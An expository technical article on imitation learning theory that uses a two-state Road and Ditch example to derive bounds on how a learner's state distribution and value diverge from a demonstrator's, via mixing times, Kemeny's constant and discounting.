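# Why similar policies lead to similar state distributions, and when a learner's value can be bounded by its distance from a demonstrator

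## Policies, the states they lead to, and ways to measure closeness

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill by copying behaviour rather than by pursuing a specified reward. The program is the *learner*, and the source of the behaviour is the *demonstrator*, which may be a human driver, a slow planning program or a larger neural network. The demonstrator is often called the "expert" in papers, but it need not be any good at the task. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a model that predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation, with recordings of the demonstrator as training data.

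A program that steers a car strongly affects what its camera shows a second later. This caused trouble for Dean Pomerleau in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving. The human stayed close to the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back from the edge. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces the modern literature on the problem to that work. A learner that rarely takes wrong actions can still meet very different situations from the demonstrator, or nearly the same ones, depending on the environment and on what each of them does after an error.

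### States, actions and a road with a ditch

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a distribution for the first state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, since any bounded reward can be rescaled to this range. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses costs between 0 and 1 instead; subtracting a cost from 1 turns it into a reward.

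A policy π gives, for each state s, a probability π(a|s) for each action a. Once the policy is in place the actions drop out of the picture and the states alone form a Markov chain, with transition probabilities

P_π(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s,a).

A policy affects the states only through this matrix. Two policies that choose different actions can still produce the same chain if those actions have the same effect on the states.

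The smallest example that shows the difficulty has two states, Road and Ditch. Each step on Road earns a reward of 1, and each step in Ditch earns 0.

| State | Action | Next state | Demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | straight | Road | always | with probability 1 − ε |
| Road | swerve | Ditch | never | with probability ε |
| Ditch | steer back | Road with probability q, otherwise Ditch | always | with probability r |
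| Ditch | sit still | Ditch | never | with probability 1 − r |

The number q belongs to the environment: it measures how hard it is to get out of the ditch for someone who is trying. The numbers ε and r belong to the learner. (This r is a probability; the reward always appears with its arguments, as r(s,a).)

Suppose that every recording starts on Road. The demonstrator can steer back from Ditch, but it goes straight forever and never needs to, so the recordings contain no Ditch states. More recordings can reduce ε, but they carry no information about r, which depends on how the learner's model extrapolates to an input unlike anything in its training data.

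### Three ways of counting visits, and the value that goes with each

How often does a policy visit a state? If the process runs for ever, the natural answer is the long-run share of time,

d_π(s) = lim (1/N) Σ_{t<N} Pr(s_t = s), as N grows without limit.

This is a *stationary distribution*, meaning that a process that starts from it has the same distribution one step later. The limit exists in every finite process (Ciosek, 2021, *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*), but it can depend on the starting state. For example, a policy of going straight on Road and sitting still in Ditch keeps the process in whichever state it starts in.

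Theorems exclude such cases by assuming either a stronger or a weaker condition on the chain. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Keith Ross, not the Stéphane Ross of the 2011 paper), call a process ergodic if under every policy the chain can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Their weaker condition, "aperiodic unichain", requires a single set of states in which the chain eventually stays, but allows transient states that it leaves for good. The demonstrator's chain in the example meets only the weaker condition, because Ditch is transient and the chain eventually stays in Road. Some of the cleanest results, including Ciosek's, therefore don't cover the example, because they assume a demonstrator that keeps returning to every state.

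The second way of counting uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less:

d_{π,γ}(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s).

The formula gives the probability that s is the last state of a process that has probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step. Such a process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, so this number is used as the episode length in discounted problems. Unlike the stationary distribution of a unichain process, the discounted distribution depends on where the process starts, though Zhang and Ross point out that it approaches the stationary distribution as γ approaches 1.

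For tasks with a fixed number of steps T, called the *horizon*, Ross and colleagues average the state distributions from all T steps.

The value of a policy has the same form in all three settings. Write ρ_π(s,a) = d_π(s) π(a|s) for the joint distribution of states and actions, with whichever d_π suits the problem. The value per step is the expected reward under it:

V(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a).

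Multiplying the value per step by T gives the total reward of an episode, and multiplying it by 1/(1 − γ) gives the usual discounted return. Comparing theorems can be confusing because some papers bound the total and others bound the value per step. One of the two factors of T in the well-known quadratic bound for behaviour cloning comes only from this conversion.

### Distances between distributions

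Value depends on the policy only through ρ_π, so the obvious thing to compare is the demonstrator's joint distribution, ρ_D, with the learner's, ρ_L. The most useful yardstick is the *total variation distance*, or TV: the largest difference in probability that two distributions p and q give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences,

TV(p,q) = max over events M of |p(M) − q(M)| = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|,

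and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. TV also has a reading in terms of paired draws. If one draws x from p and y from q, and arranges the joint randomness so that the two agree as often as possible, TV is the probability that they still differ.

TV is the right distance for questions about value, for a reason that takes a few lines. Let f be any function with values between 0 and 1. The difference between its averages under p and under q is Σ_x (p(x) − q(x)) f(x). To make this as large as possible, set f to 1 wherever p exceeds q and to 0 everywhere else. The sum then collects all of p's surplus over q, and that surplus is exactly TV(p,q), since the surpluses and the deficits are equal in size and TV is half of their total. With the reward in the place of f,

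V(π_D) − V(π_L) ≤ TV(ρ_D, ρ_L).

Equality holds for the reward function that is 1 on the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits more often than the learner and 0 on all others. So the learner's value per step is within η of the demonstrator's for every reward between 0 and 1 if and only if the two state-action distributions are within η in TV.

Ciosek proves the equivalence with an unnecessary factor of 2 in one direction. The proof adds up the absolute differences, which counts both surpluses and deficits, but only one of the two can increase the gap in expected reward under any single reward function.

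The equivalence considers *all* rewards together, so under a particular reward a learner far from the demonstrator may lose little value. For example, a learner that always keeps to the left lane where the demonstrator keeps to the right is at TV distance 1 from it, but may lose no value. In the Road and Ditch example, however, the reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so the gap in value per step exactly equals the TV distance between the learner's and demonstrator's state distributions.

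Where does a difference between ρ_D and ρ_L come from? Adding and subtracting d_D(s) π_L(a|s) splits it into two parts, and the triangle inequality gives

TV(ρ_D, ρ_L) ≤ TV(d_D, d_L) + Σ_s d_D(s) TV(π_D(·|s), π_L(·|s)).

The last term compares action choices in the same state, and supervised learning can make it small. The term TV(d_D, d_L) is the shift in the state distribution, which supervised learning does not directly reduce. Most of the theory consists of attempts to bound this shift by the disagreement over actions multiplied by an *amplification factor*.

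Two other measures of closeness come up constantly because TV is awkward to train on. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

with natural logarithms throughout. Fitting a model to recorded actions by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrator's action distribution to the learner's, averaged over the recorded states. KL is not symmetric, and it is infinite as soon as q rules out something that p allows. On Road, the divergence from the demonstrator to the learner is finite, whereas the divergence from the learner to the demonstrator is infinite for any ε above zero, because the learner sometimes swerves and the demonstrator never does.

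Pinsker's inequality connects KL to TV:

TV(p,q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

A KL divergence of 0.02, for instance, guarantees a TV of at most 0.1. Halving this bound on TV requires a fourfold reduction in KL. Zhang and Ross apply the inequality state by state and then average. Because the square root is concave, the average TV between two policies is at most the square root of half their average KL. No general inequality gives an upper bound on KL in terms of TV. For example, the swerving learner's TV from the demonstrator on Road can be arbitrarily small while one of the two KL divergences between them stays infinite.

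The *Hellinger distance* H avoids the infinities. Its square is

H²(p,q) = Σ_x (√p(x) − √q(x))²,

which is symmetric and lies between 0 and 2 (some authors halve it). It sits close to both of the other measures: ½H² ≤ TV ≤ H, and H² ≤ KL. What earns it a place here is its behaviour on sequences. For two runs of independent draws, the quantity 1 − ½H² for the whole run is the product of the same quantities for the single draws. TV has no such rule, which makes Hellinger distance the handier tool when one wants to compare whole episodes instead of single actions.

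### How fast a chain settles

A wrong action matters more if its effects last. The *mixing time* of a chain, t_mix, measures how long they can last. It is the smallest number of steps after which the state distribution is within TV distance ¼ of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting state. The ¼ is a convention, and any threshold below ½ would work. With ¼, the distance is at most 2^(−k) after k mixing times.

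Ciosek uses this to bound the sum of the distances over all future steps. The first t_mix steps contribute at most t_mix to the sum, the next t_mix steps at most half as much, and the next a quarter, so the total is at most 2·t_mix. Combined with the bound on value, this means that starting from the worst possible state instead of the stationary distribution lowers total reward by at most 2·t_mix, however long the process runs.

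Mixing times vary widely. A random walk on a ring of n states that stays put half the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbour has a mixing time between n²/32 and n² steps, so a ring ten times as large takes on the order of a hundred times as long. Mixing time also depends on the policy as well as the environment. On Road and Ditch, the speed at which the demonstrator's chain settles depends on q, while the learner's also depends on ε and r. A learner that seldom steers back can take much longer than the demonstrator to recover from the same ditch.

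### Disagreement, and on whose states

To say how much two policies disagree overall, one averages the TV between their action choices over states, and there are two obvious sets of states to average over. *Disagreement on the demonstrator's states* weights each state by how often the demonstrator visits it:

δ_D = Σ_s d_D(s) TV(π_D(·|s), π_L(·|s)).

*Disagreement on the learner's own states*, δ_L, is the same sum with d_L in place of d_D.

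Ross and colleagues compare the two as training objectives, with a general loss in place of TV. Behaviour cloning minimises the loss on the demonstrator's states, because those are the states in the recordings. Ideally, one would minimise the loss on the learner's own states, but this is much harder. Every change to the learner changes the distribution over which the loss is averaged. With unknown dynamics, the only way to sample from that distribution is to run the learner, and the objective need not be convex even when the loss in each state is.

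The mismatch is usually called *covariate shift*. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as the learner's actions leading to states that the demonstrator rarely or never visited, where further errors are likely. More data does not always remove the first error. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) isolates the part of the error that remains when the learner's policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, which neither a better algorithm nor more computation reduces.

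Spencer and colleagues give a case where the two averages differ greatly. A car learns from recordings in which the driver's previous action nearly always predicts the current one, because someone who was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking. A model that just repeats the last action scores very well on held-out recordings. On the road, once the model brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input, so it brakes again, and the car stays stuck in a state that the human would have left at once. Spencer and colleagues argue that this is only covariate shift, not the confusion of cause and correlation that earlier work blamed.

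If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator does, then δ_L is at most C·δ_D. Spencer and colleagues base their middle category of imitation problems, between the easy and the hard, on a finite ratio of this kind. Even without such a ratio, δ_D and δ_L differ by at most TV(d_D, d_L), so they are close whenever the state distributions are. This holds because the TV between the two policies' action choices is a function of the state with values between 0 and 1, so the argument that bounded the gap in value applies to it unchanged.

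On Road and Ditch, the ratio C is infinite for every ε above zero, because the learner spends some time in a state that the demonstrator never enters. The average disagreement between the two policies over the demonstrator's states depends only on ε. The average over the learner's states also depends on r, because those states include Ditch. A test on fresh recordings from the same demonstrator would therefore give the same score to a learner that always steers back and to one that never does.

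## A process that never ends: how the long-run state distribution responds to a change of policy

A process that never ends gives a learner unlimited time to drift away from the demonstrator's states, and neither a last step nor a discount factor limits the damage. The limit comes from forgetting. If the demonstrator's chain soon settles from any start, the effect of a single odd action fades, and the long-run share of time in each state can move only so far. With t_mix for the demonstrator's mixing time, the bound is

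TV(d_L, d_D) ≤ 2 · t_mix · δ_L.

In particular, if the action choices of two policies are within TV η of each other in every state, then δ_L is at most η and the long-run state distributions are within 2·t_mix·η of each other. Closeness on the demonstrator's states alone is not enough, because the learner may end up in other states. The bound comes from an exact formula for d_L − d_D. A second exact formula for the same difference averages over the demonstrator's states instead of the learner's, and reinforcement learning papers have mostly used that one.

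### Two exact formulas

Write d_D and d_L as row vectors, so that d_D = d_D P_D and d_L = d_L P_L, and let 𝟏 be a column of ones. Then 𝟏d is the square matrix whose rows all equal d. The *fundamental matrix* of a chain is

Z = (I − P + 𝟏d)^(−1).

The inverse exists whenever the chain is unichain, meaning that it has a single *recurrent class* in which it eventually stays. Suppose that some row vector x satisfies x(I − P + 𝟏d) = 0. Multiplying on the right by 𝟏 gives x𝟏 = 0, because P𝟏 = 𝟏 and d𝟏 = 1. The entries of x therefore add up to zero, and the equation reduces to x = xP. With one recurrent class, the only solutions of x = xP are multiples of d. Since the entries of d add up to one, x must be zero.

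Now multiply the difference between the two stationary distributions by the learner's version of that matrix:

(d_L − d_D)(I − P_L + 𝟏d_L)
= d_L − d_D − d_L P_L + d_D P_L + (d_L − d_D)𝟏d_L
= −d_D + d_D P_L
= d_D(P_L − P_D).

The second step uses d_L P_L = d_L, and drops the last term because both distributions add up to 1. The third step writes d_D as d_D P_D. Multiplying on the right by Z_L gives the *demonstrator-weighted formula*:

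d_L − d_D = d_D (P_L − P_D) Z_L.

The demonstrator's matrix works just as well:

(d_L − d_D)(I − P_D + 𝟏d_D)
= d_L − d_D − d_L P_D + d_D P_D
= d_L − d_L P_D
= d_L(P_L − P_D).

Here d_D P_D cancels d_D, and the last step writes d_L as d_L P_L. Multiplying by Z_D gives the *learner-weighted formula*:

d_L − d_D = d_L (P_L − P_D) Z_D.

Both formulas are exact, however much the two policies differ. Zhang and Ross prove the demonstrator-weighted one. *The Computation of Key Properties of Markov Chains via Perturbations* (2016) gives the learner-weighted one for Markov chains in general, with Z − 𝟏d (the "group inverse" of I − P) in place of Z. The result is the same because each row of P_L − P_D sums to zero, which makes the 𝟏d term zero.

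What does Z do? If the chain does not cycle with a fixed period, one can expand it as

Z = I + (P − 𝟏d) + (P² − 𝟏d) + (P³ − 𝟏d) + …

The 𝟏d terms vanish again when P_L − P_D multiplies them, which leaves

d_L − d_D = Σ_t d_L (P_L − P_D) P_D^t, with t running from 0 upwards.

Each term compares two cases that begin after the learner has been acting for a very long time. In one the learner takes the next step, and in the other the demonstrator does. The demonstrator then acts for t steps in both cases, and the term is the difference that remains between the two state distributions. In the demonstrator-weighted formula, the demonstrator acts for a very long time before the step where the two cases differ, and the learner acts after it. So whichever of them acts after that step determines how long the effects of the difference last.

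One formula combines Z_L with disagreement on the demonstrator's states. Recordings are enough to estimate that disagreement, but Z_L depends on what the learner does in states that the recordings may not contain. The other formula combines Z_D with disagreement on the learner's own states. Recordings can't supply that disagreement, but Z_D is fixed before training starts because it depends only on the environment and the demonstrator.

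The formulas also need different assumptions. The demonstrator-weighted formula inverts the learner's matrix, so it requires the learner's chain to have a single recurrent class, but d_D can be any stationary distribution of the demonstrator. The learner-weighted formula requires a single recurrent class in the demonstrator's chain and assumes nothing about the learner's, which may have several recurrent classes, cycle forever, or settle very slowly. In every case, d_L is the learner's long-run distribution from wherever it starts.

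### From the formula to the mixing-time bound

Let u = d_L(P_L − P_D), the difference that a single step makes. Its size is at most the disagreement on the learner's own states:

½ Σ_{s′} |u(s′)|
≤ Σ_s d_L(s) · ½ Σ_{s′} |Σ_a P(s′|s,a)(π_L(a|s) − π_D(a|s))|
≤ Σ_s d_L(s) · ½ Σ_a |π_L(a|s) − π_D(a|s)|
= δ_L.

Both inequalities move an absolute value inside a sum, and the second also uses that P(s′|s,a) sums to 1 over s′. The inequalities can be very loose, since policies that disagree completely may still produce the same chain.

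The entries of u add up to zero, so its positive and negative parts have the same total, m, which is at most δ_L. One can therefore write u = m(v − w), where v and w are probability distributions. After t more steps with the demonstrator in control, what remains is m(vP_D^t − wP_D^t), and half the sum of its absolute entries is m times the TV distance between two copies of the demonstrator's chain, one started from v and the other from w. Let g(t) be the largest such distance over all pairs of starting states. Adding up the terms gives

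TV(d_L, d_D) ≤ δ_L · (g(0) + g(1) + g(2) + …).

The function g never exceeds 1, never increases, and satisfies g(s + t) ≤ g(s)g(t). At t_mix each copy is within ¼ of d_D, so the copies are within ½ of each other and g(t_mix) ≤ ½. It follows that g(2·t_mix) ≤ ¼, and the bound halves again with every further t_mix steps. The sum is therefore at most 2·t_mix, by the same argument that bounded the sum of distances from stationarity.

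The factor is 2 because the argument compares the two copies with each other. Bounding each copy's distance from d_D and then adding the two distances would give a factor of 4.

There is a quicker route to the same constant. Start the demonstrator's chain from d_L and run it for t_mix steps. Each step moves the distribution by at most δ_L, so it ends within t_mix·δ_L of d_L. The same run also brings the distribution closer to d_D, to at most half the original distance. Hence

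TV(d_L, d_D) ≤ t_mix · δ_L + ½ · TV(d_L, d_D),

and moving the last term to the left gives 2·t_mix·δ_L again.

A bound on value follows at once. The earlier split of the state-action distance into shift and disagreement works equally well with the learner's states as weights, so

V(π_D) − V(π_L) ≤ (2·t_mix + 1) · δ_L

for every reward between 0 and 1. Ciosek's guarantee for a learner rewarded for agreeing with the demonstrator also depends on the demonstrator's mixing time.

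Can recordings ever be enough? They can if something else keeps the policies close in unvisited states. Suppose that their action choices are within η in every state. The earlier limit on the gap between δ_L and δ_D, which was the shift itself, then shrinks to η times the shift, so δ_L ≤ δ_D + η·TV(d_L, d_D). Putting this into the bound gives

TV(d_L, d_D) ≤ 2·t_mix·δ_D / (1 − 2·t_mix·η),

provided that 2·t_mix·η is below 1. The closeness in every state can be much looser than the average closeness on the recordings. It only has to be small compared with 1/t_mix.

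The mixing-time bound needs one more step when the demonstrator cycles. For example, if a guard walks a fixed circuit of n stations, the chain has one recurrent class, so Z_D exists, but the chain never settles and its mixing time is infinite. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, handle such chains by replacing P with the "lazy" matrix (P + I)/2, which makes the chain stay where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise move according to P. The replacement leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. Using it for both policies also halves P_L − P_D, so the bound becomes the lazy mixing time multiplied by δ_L, without the factor of 2.

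The mixing time is a sometimes crude summary of Z_D, and for the guard the bound it gives is valid but loose. The lazy walk takes on the order of n² steps to mix, whereas solving for the shift directly gives an amplification factor of at most n/4.

### The road and the ditch in the long run

In the example, the learner swerves off Road with probability ε and, once in Ditch, steers back with probability r, which works with probability q. Let x be its long-run share of time in Ditch. In the long run it must enter Ditch as often as it leaves, so (1 − x)ε = x·r·q, and

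x = ε/(ε + rq).

The demonstrator spends no time in Ditch in the long run, so x is also the TV distance between the two state distributions. With ε = 0.01 throughout:

| q (success of steering back) | r (how often the learner tries) | Disagreement on the demonstrator's states | Disagreement on the learner's own states | Learner's share of time in Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
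| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

When q is 1, three learners with the same score on fresh recordings spend about 1%, 50% and 100% of their time in Ditch. Disagreement measured on each learner's own states distinguishes the learners, because it exactly equals x, the share of time spent in Ditch. Road contributes (1 − x)ε to this disagreement and Ditch contributes x(1 − r). The first term equals x·r by the balance equation, so the sum is x.

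In the last row, the learner always steers back when it is in Ditch, as the demonstrator would, and it disagrees with the demonstrator on only half a percent of its own steps. It still spends half its time in Ditch, because getting out takes 100 steps on average even for the demonstrator. Low disagreement on the learner's own states is therefore reassuring only if the demonstrator recovers quickly.

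The contrast holds in general. The Ditch share equals the disagreement on the demonstrator's states multiplied by an amplification factor of 1/(ε + rq), which can be as large as 1/ε. It also equals the disagreement on the learner's own states multiplied by 1/(1 − r(1 − q)), which never exceeds 1/q, however badly the learner behaves.

If more recordings reduce ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 for a learner with r = 0, it lasts 10,000 steps on average before its first swerve instead of 100. Its long-run share of time in Ditch is still 1, because the factor 1/ε grows exactly as fast as the disagreement shrinks.

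With q = 1 the demonstrator's chain settles in one step, and the mixing-time bound is twice the true shift. With q = 0.01 the distance from Ditch to stationarity is 0.99^t after t steps and first falls to ¼ at t = 138. The bound for the last row is then 2 × 138 × 0.005 = 1.38, which is uninformative because no TV distance exceeds 1. Replacing 2 × 138 with the exact factor of 100 gives the correct value, 0.5. With the same q and ε = 0.001, the true shift falls to 0.09 and the bound to 0.25, so the bound becomes informative once the learner is good enough.

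### Where continuity fails

A small change of policy can cause a large change in the long-run distribution. In the example, suppose r = 0, so that the learner never steers back. For every ε above zero, however small, the learner eventually swerves, and its long-run share of time in Ditch is 1. At ε = 0, a learner that starts on Road stays there, and the share is 0. The two transition matrices differ by only ε in a single row.

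At ε = 0, the chain has two recurrent classes, Road and Ditch, and any split of the time between them is stationary. Even a tiny change to the chain can single out one split, which depends on the direction of the change. If q = 1 and ε and r shrink toward 0 with ε = cr, the Ditch share stays at c/(1 + c). Arbitrarily small changes can therefore produce any Ditch share strictly between 0 and 1, depending on c.

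A bound that multiplies disagreement on the learner's states by an amplification factor can also fail if the demonstrator's chain has two recurrent classes. Suppose the demonstrator goes straight on Road, and so stays there, but would sit still in Ditch. The learner also sits still in Ditch, but on Road it swerves into Ditch with probability ε > 0 at each step. In the long run the learner is always in Ditch, where the two policies agree, so disagreement on its own states is 0. A demonstrator that started on Road is still there, so the shift between the two long-run distributions is 1, and the bound fails for any finite amplification factor.

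For the demonstrator-weighted formula, suppose the demonstrator steers back with q = 1, while the learner goes straight on Road and sits still in Ditch. Both start in Ditch. The demonstrator moves to Road and stays there. The policies agree on Road, so δ_D is 0 even though the learner never leaves Ditch.

Real processes are more likely to come close to this failure than to exhibit it exactly. If q is one in a million, the demonstrator's chain has a single recurrent class and every theorem applies, but the amplification factor can be as large as a million. Discounting removes the discontinuity, because the process then stops after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is too few for a vanishing ε to have much effect.

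### Kemeny's constant

Zhang and Ross wanted a bound for an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The algorithm has data from its current policy and has to decide how far it can safely move to a new one. In the terms used here, the current policy is the demonstrator and the new one the learner. Their Lemma 3 is

TV(d_L, d_D) ≤ (κ* − 1) · δ_D,

where κ* is the largest value of *Kemeny's constant* for any policy in the environment.

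To define the constant, let M(s,s′) be the expected number of steps that a chain takes to reach s′ from s, or to return to s if s′ is s itself. Choose the target s′ at random, with the chain's own stationary distribution d, and average:

κ = Σ_{s′} d(s′) M(s,s′).

The expected return time to s is 1/d(s), so the case s′ = s contributes 1 to κ. κ − 1 is therefore the average time to reach a random target, counted as zero if the chain is already there.

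The average number of steps to the target does not depend on the starting state. If the learner's road-and-ditch chain starts on Road, the target is Ditch with probability ε/(ε + rq), and getting there takes 1/ε steps on average, so κ − 1 = 1/(ε + rq). If it starts in Ditch, the target is Road with probability rq/(ε + rq), and getting there takes 1/(rq) steps on average, so the product is again 1/(ε + rq).

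In general, let k(s) be the average time to reach the target from s. Taking one step adds 1 to the count. If that step lands on the target s′, the count should stop, but averaging k over the next state adds a full return time, 1/d(s′). The target is s′ with probability d(s′), and the step lands there with probability P(s,s′), so the average excess is Σ d(s′)P(s,s′)/d(s′) = Σ P(s,s′) = 1, which cancels the 1 added for the step. So k(s) equals the average of k over the next state. In a chain that can get from any state to any other, this holds for every s only if k is constant.

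Kemeny's constant also equals the trace of Z, the sum of its diagonal entries. For the ring of n states from the discussion of mixing times, κ − 1 is (n² − 1)/3, or 33 steps when n = 10.

The proof of Lemma 3 starts from the demonstrator-weighted formula. Zhang and Ross express Z_L through the learner's first passage times:

Z_L = I − M_L·diag(d_L) + (a matrix with identical rows).

The product of P_L − P_D and the matrix with identical rows is zero. The remaining matrix has zeros on its diagonal and −M_L(s,s′)d_L(s′) everywhere else, so the absolute values in each row add up to κ_L − 1. Since the one-step difference has size at most δ_D, the shift is at most (κ_L − 1)·δ_D.

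Only the last line replaces the learner's own constant with the maximum over all policies, so that the bound no longer depends on the particular learner. This can make the bound much looser. On Road and Ditch, κ_L − 1 = 1/(ε + rq) grows without limit as ε and r shrink, and the environment fails the ergodicity assumption of Lemma 3 anyway. The inequality with the learner's own constant still holds whenever ε and r are above zero, and in this example it is exact. For q = 1 and r = 0.01, it gives 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

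For chains with transient states, Zhang and Ross replace κ* − 1 with the largest sum of absolute values in any row of Z, again maximised over policies. For the demonstrator's chain on Road and Ditch, the largest row sum is 2/q − 1, nearly twice the factor of 1/q that the example needs.

A more serious weakness is that Kemeny's constant grows with the number of states even when the chain mixes quickly. In a chain with n states, κ − 1 is at least (n − 1)/2. Suppose that, under the demonstrator, each new state is drawn uniformly from 1,000 states, independently of the previous one. The true amplification factor on the learner's own states is 1, the mixing-time bound gives 2, and κ − 1 is 999. Zhang and Ross also give an upper limit with the same factor of n − 1, κ ≤ 1 + (n − 1)/(1 − λ), where λ is the size of the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue and approaches 1 in slowly mixing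 chains. When states are camera images or paragraphs of text, there are so many possible states that a bound of this kind has no numerical use.

One reason to average over the demonstrator's states is that the learner's states may not be available to sample. Zhang and Ross also prove an exact expression for the gain in long-run reward, as an average over the new policy's states. But their algorithm can't sample states from a policy it has not yet chosen, so it uses the current policy's states instead. Lemma 3 bounds the resulting error.

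They say the resulting constant is impractical to calculate in large problems, so they tune the step size by trial and take from the theory only the principle that steps should be smaller when the chain mixes slowly. With this method, a simulated humanoid collected 50.1% more reward, over runs of up to 1,000 steps, than with the best discounted version of the same algorithm. This result supports optimising long-run reward directly, but it doesn't test the lemma, because they didn't use Kemeny's constant to set the step size.

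### Perturbation theory before and after imitation learning

This mathematics began outside the study of policies, with probabilists and numerical analysts who asked how errors in a transition matrix affect its stationary distribution. In 1968 Schweitzer gave formulas for the change, based on the fundamental matrix. Later authors looked for a *condition number*, a single number that bounds the change when multiplied by the size of the error. They proposed many, and the bibliography of *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) lists papers that measure sensitivity by first passage times, by group inverses and by "ergodicity coefficients", which describe how quickly two copies of a chain come together. Cho and Meyer compared the main condition numbers in 2001, and Zhang and Ross's proof builds on their work. Mitrophanov's 2005 bounds use the speed of convergence, as the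 mixing-time bound does.

Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott (2016), in *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains*, examined how such bounds behave as the system grows, which is where Kemeny's constant does badly. They also showed that perturbation bounds can prove that a stable chain stays stable under a scaled perturbation towards an unstable one. This is much like the case where a demonstrator lets an incompetent learner act on a small fraction of steps.

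The classical bounds usually measure the error by the largest change in any row of the matrix. This is reasonable for rounding errors but not for a learner trained on recordings, because the largest change may well occur in a state that the learner hardly ever visits. The formulas with d_D or d_L in front are suitable for imitation because they weight each row by how often the process uses it.

Two recent papers on reinforcement learning need the same kind of bound, and both measure the change of policy by its largest value over states. Nanda and Chen study Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from experience how much reward each action eventually brings. The policy changes after every update, so the stationary distribution keeps moving, and the analysis has to limit how far it moves. Suppose that the lazy chain is within Cρ^t of stationarity after t steps, and let η be the largest change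 in the policy. Then no state-action pair's long-run probability changes by more than

2η · log(4C/η) / log(1/ρ).

This is slightly worse than proportional to η. With C = 1, log(4C/η) is 10.6 at η = 0.0001 and 19.8 at η = 0.00000001.

A logarithm of this kind appears when one follows the two chains for n steps, bounds the difference up to that point by n times the disagreement, and bounds everything after it by Cρ^n, because the best n grows like log(1/η). Nanda and Chen cut off an infinite sum this way in the proof of a companion result. The quicker derivation of the mixing-time bound also stops after a fixed number of steps, but it bounds the remainder by half of the shift itself, which removes the logarithm. The extra logarithm matters little for Nanda and Chen's purposes, because logarithms appear in their final error bound only as a fourth power, in a term that shrinks with the square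 of the learning rate.

The constants C and ρ deserve more attention than the logarithm. Nanda and Chen assume only that *some* policy can get from any state to any other, so they have to prove that each policy the algorithm uses mixes. Their guarantee scales with a power of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any action, so it vanishes for deterministic policies. Their test environment shows why. It has 20 states in a circle and ten actions, nine of which leave the state unchanged. A policy that never picks the tenth action stays in its starting state forever, so each of the 20 states is its own recurrent class.

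*Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) studies queues that can grow without limit, so the number of states is infinite. Kemeny's constant is no help there, because it is at least (n − 1)/2 for n states. The paper keeps every policy stable by letting a learned rule decide which queue each server works on only while the total number of waiting jobs is at most a threshold H. Above H, a fixed rule called back-pressure takes over, which is known to keep the queues stable whenever any rule can. Any two policies in the class therefore agree in all but finitely many states, and one pair of constants C and ρ describes the mixing of all of them.

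Their bound on the sum of absolute changes in the stationary distribution is

2C · e^(b(H+N)) / (1 − ρ)

times a limit on how much the action probabilities change in any state with at most H jobs. Here N is the number of queues and b a small positive constant that does not depend on the policy. There is no logarithm, and the 1/(1 − ρ) is the sum of the series 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, which plays the part of the mixing time. The exponential allows for the longer time that a crowded network takes to settle. It can make the bound enormous, but Wang and colleagues need only a finite number that holds for every policy in the class, because their aim is to prove that average cost varies smoothly with the policy's parameters.

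## A discounted process: bounding the difference in value

In a process that never ends, the effect of an odd action fades only as fast as the chain forgets where it was. A discount factor makes every process forget at a known rate, however slowly the environment itself settles. If the state distributions and the two disagreements all count discounted visits, then

TV(d_L, d_D) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · δ_D and TV(d_L, d_D) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · δ_L.

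Neither inequality assumes anything about mixing, so both hold even if either chain cycles forever or has several recurrent classes. Without such an assumption, though, the amplification factor grows without limit as γ approaches 1, even in environments where the true shift stays small.

### Discounting as a restart

Instead of stopping with probability 1 − γ after each step, let the process restart from a fresh state drawn from the starting distribution, μ. In the sum that defines d_π, the term for t = 0 is (1 − γ)μ, and the remaining terms repeat the whole sum one step later, so

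d_π = γ d_π P_π + (1 − γ) μ.

This equation means that d_π is the stationary distribution of the restarting chain, which follows P_π with probability γ and otherwise jumps back to a starting state. The long-run argument therefore applies to it. If two copies of the demonstrator's restarting chain begin in different states but restart at the same times and in the same new states, they are identical from the first restart onwards, so they still differ after t steps with probability at most γ^t. The sum g(0) + g(1) + g(2) + …, which gave twice the mixing time before, is now at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

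Both policies restart in the same way, so they differ only on the other steps, and the one-step difference between them is at most γδ_L. Multiplying this by 1/(1 − γ) gives the bound γ/(1 − γ) · δ_L.

The version with δ_D uses the learner's restarting chain instead of the demonstrator's. Without a discount, this swap could weaken the bound, because the learner's chain could settle far more slowly than the demonstrator's. Restarts put the same cap on both chains' memory, so the same factor works with either policy's states.

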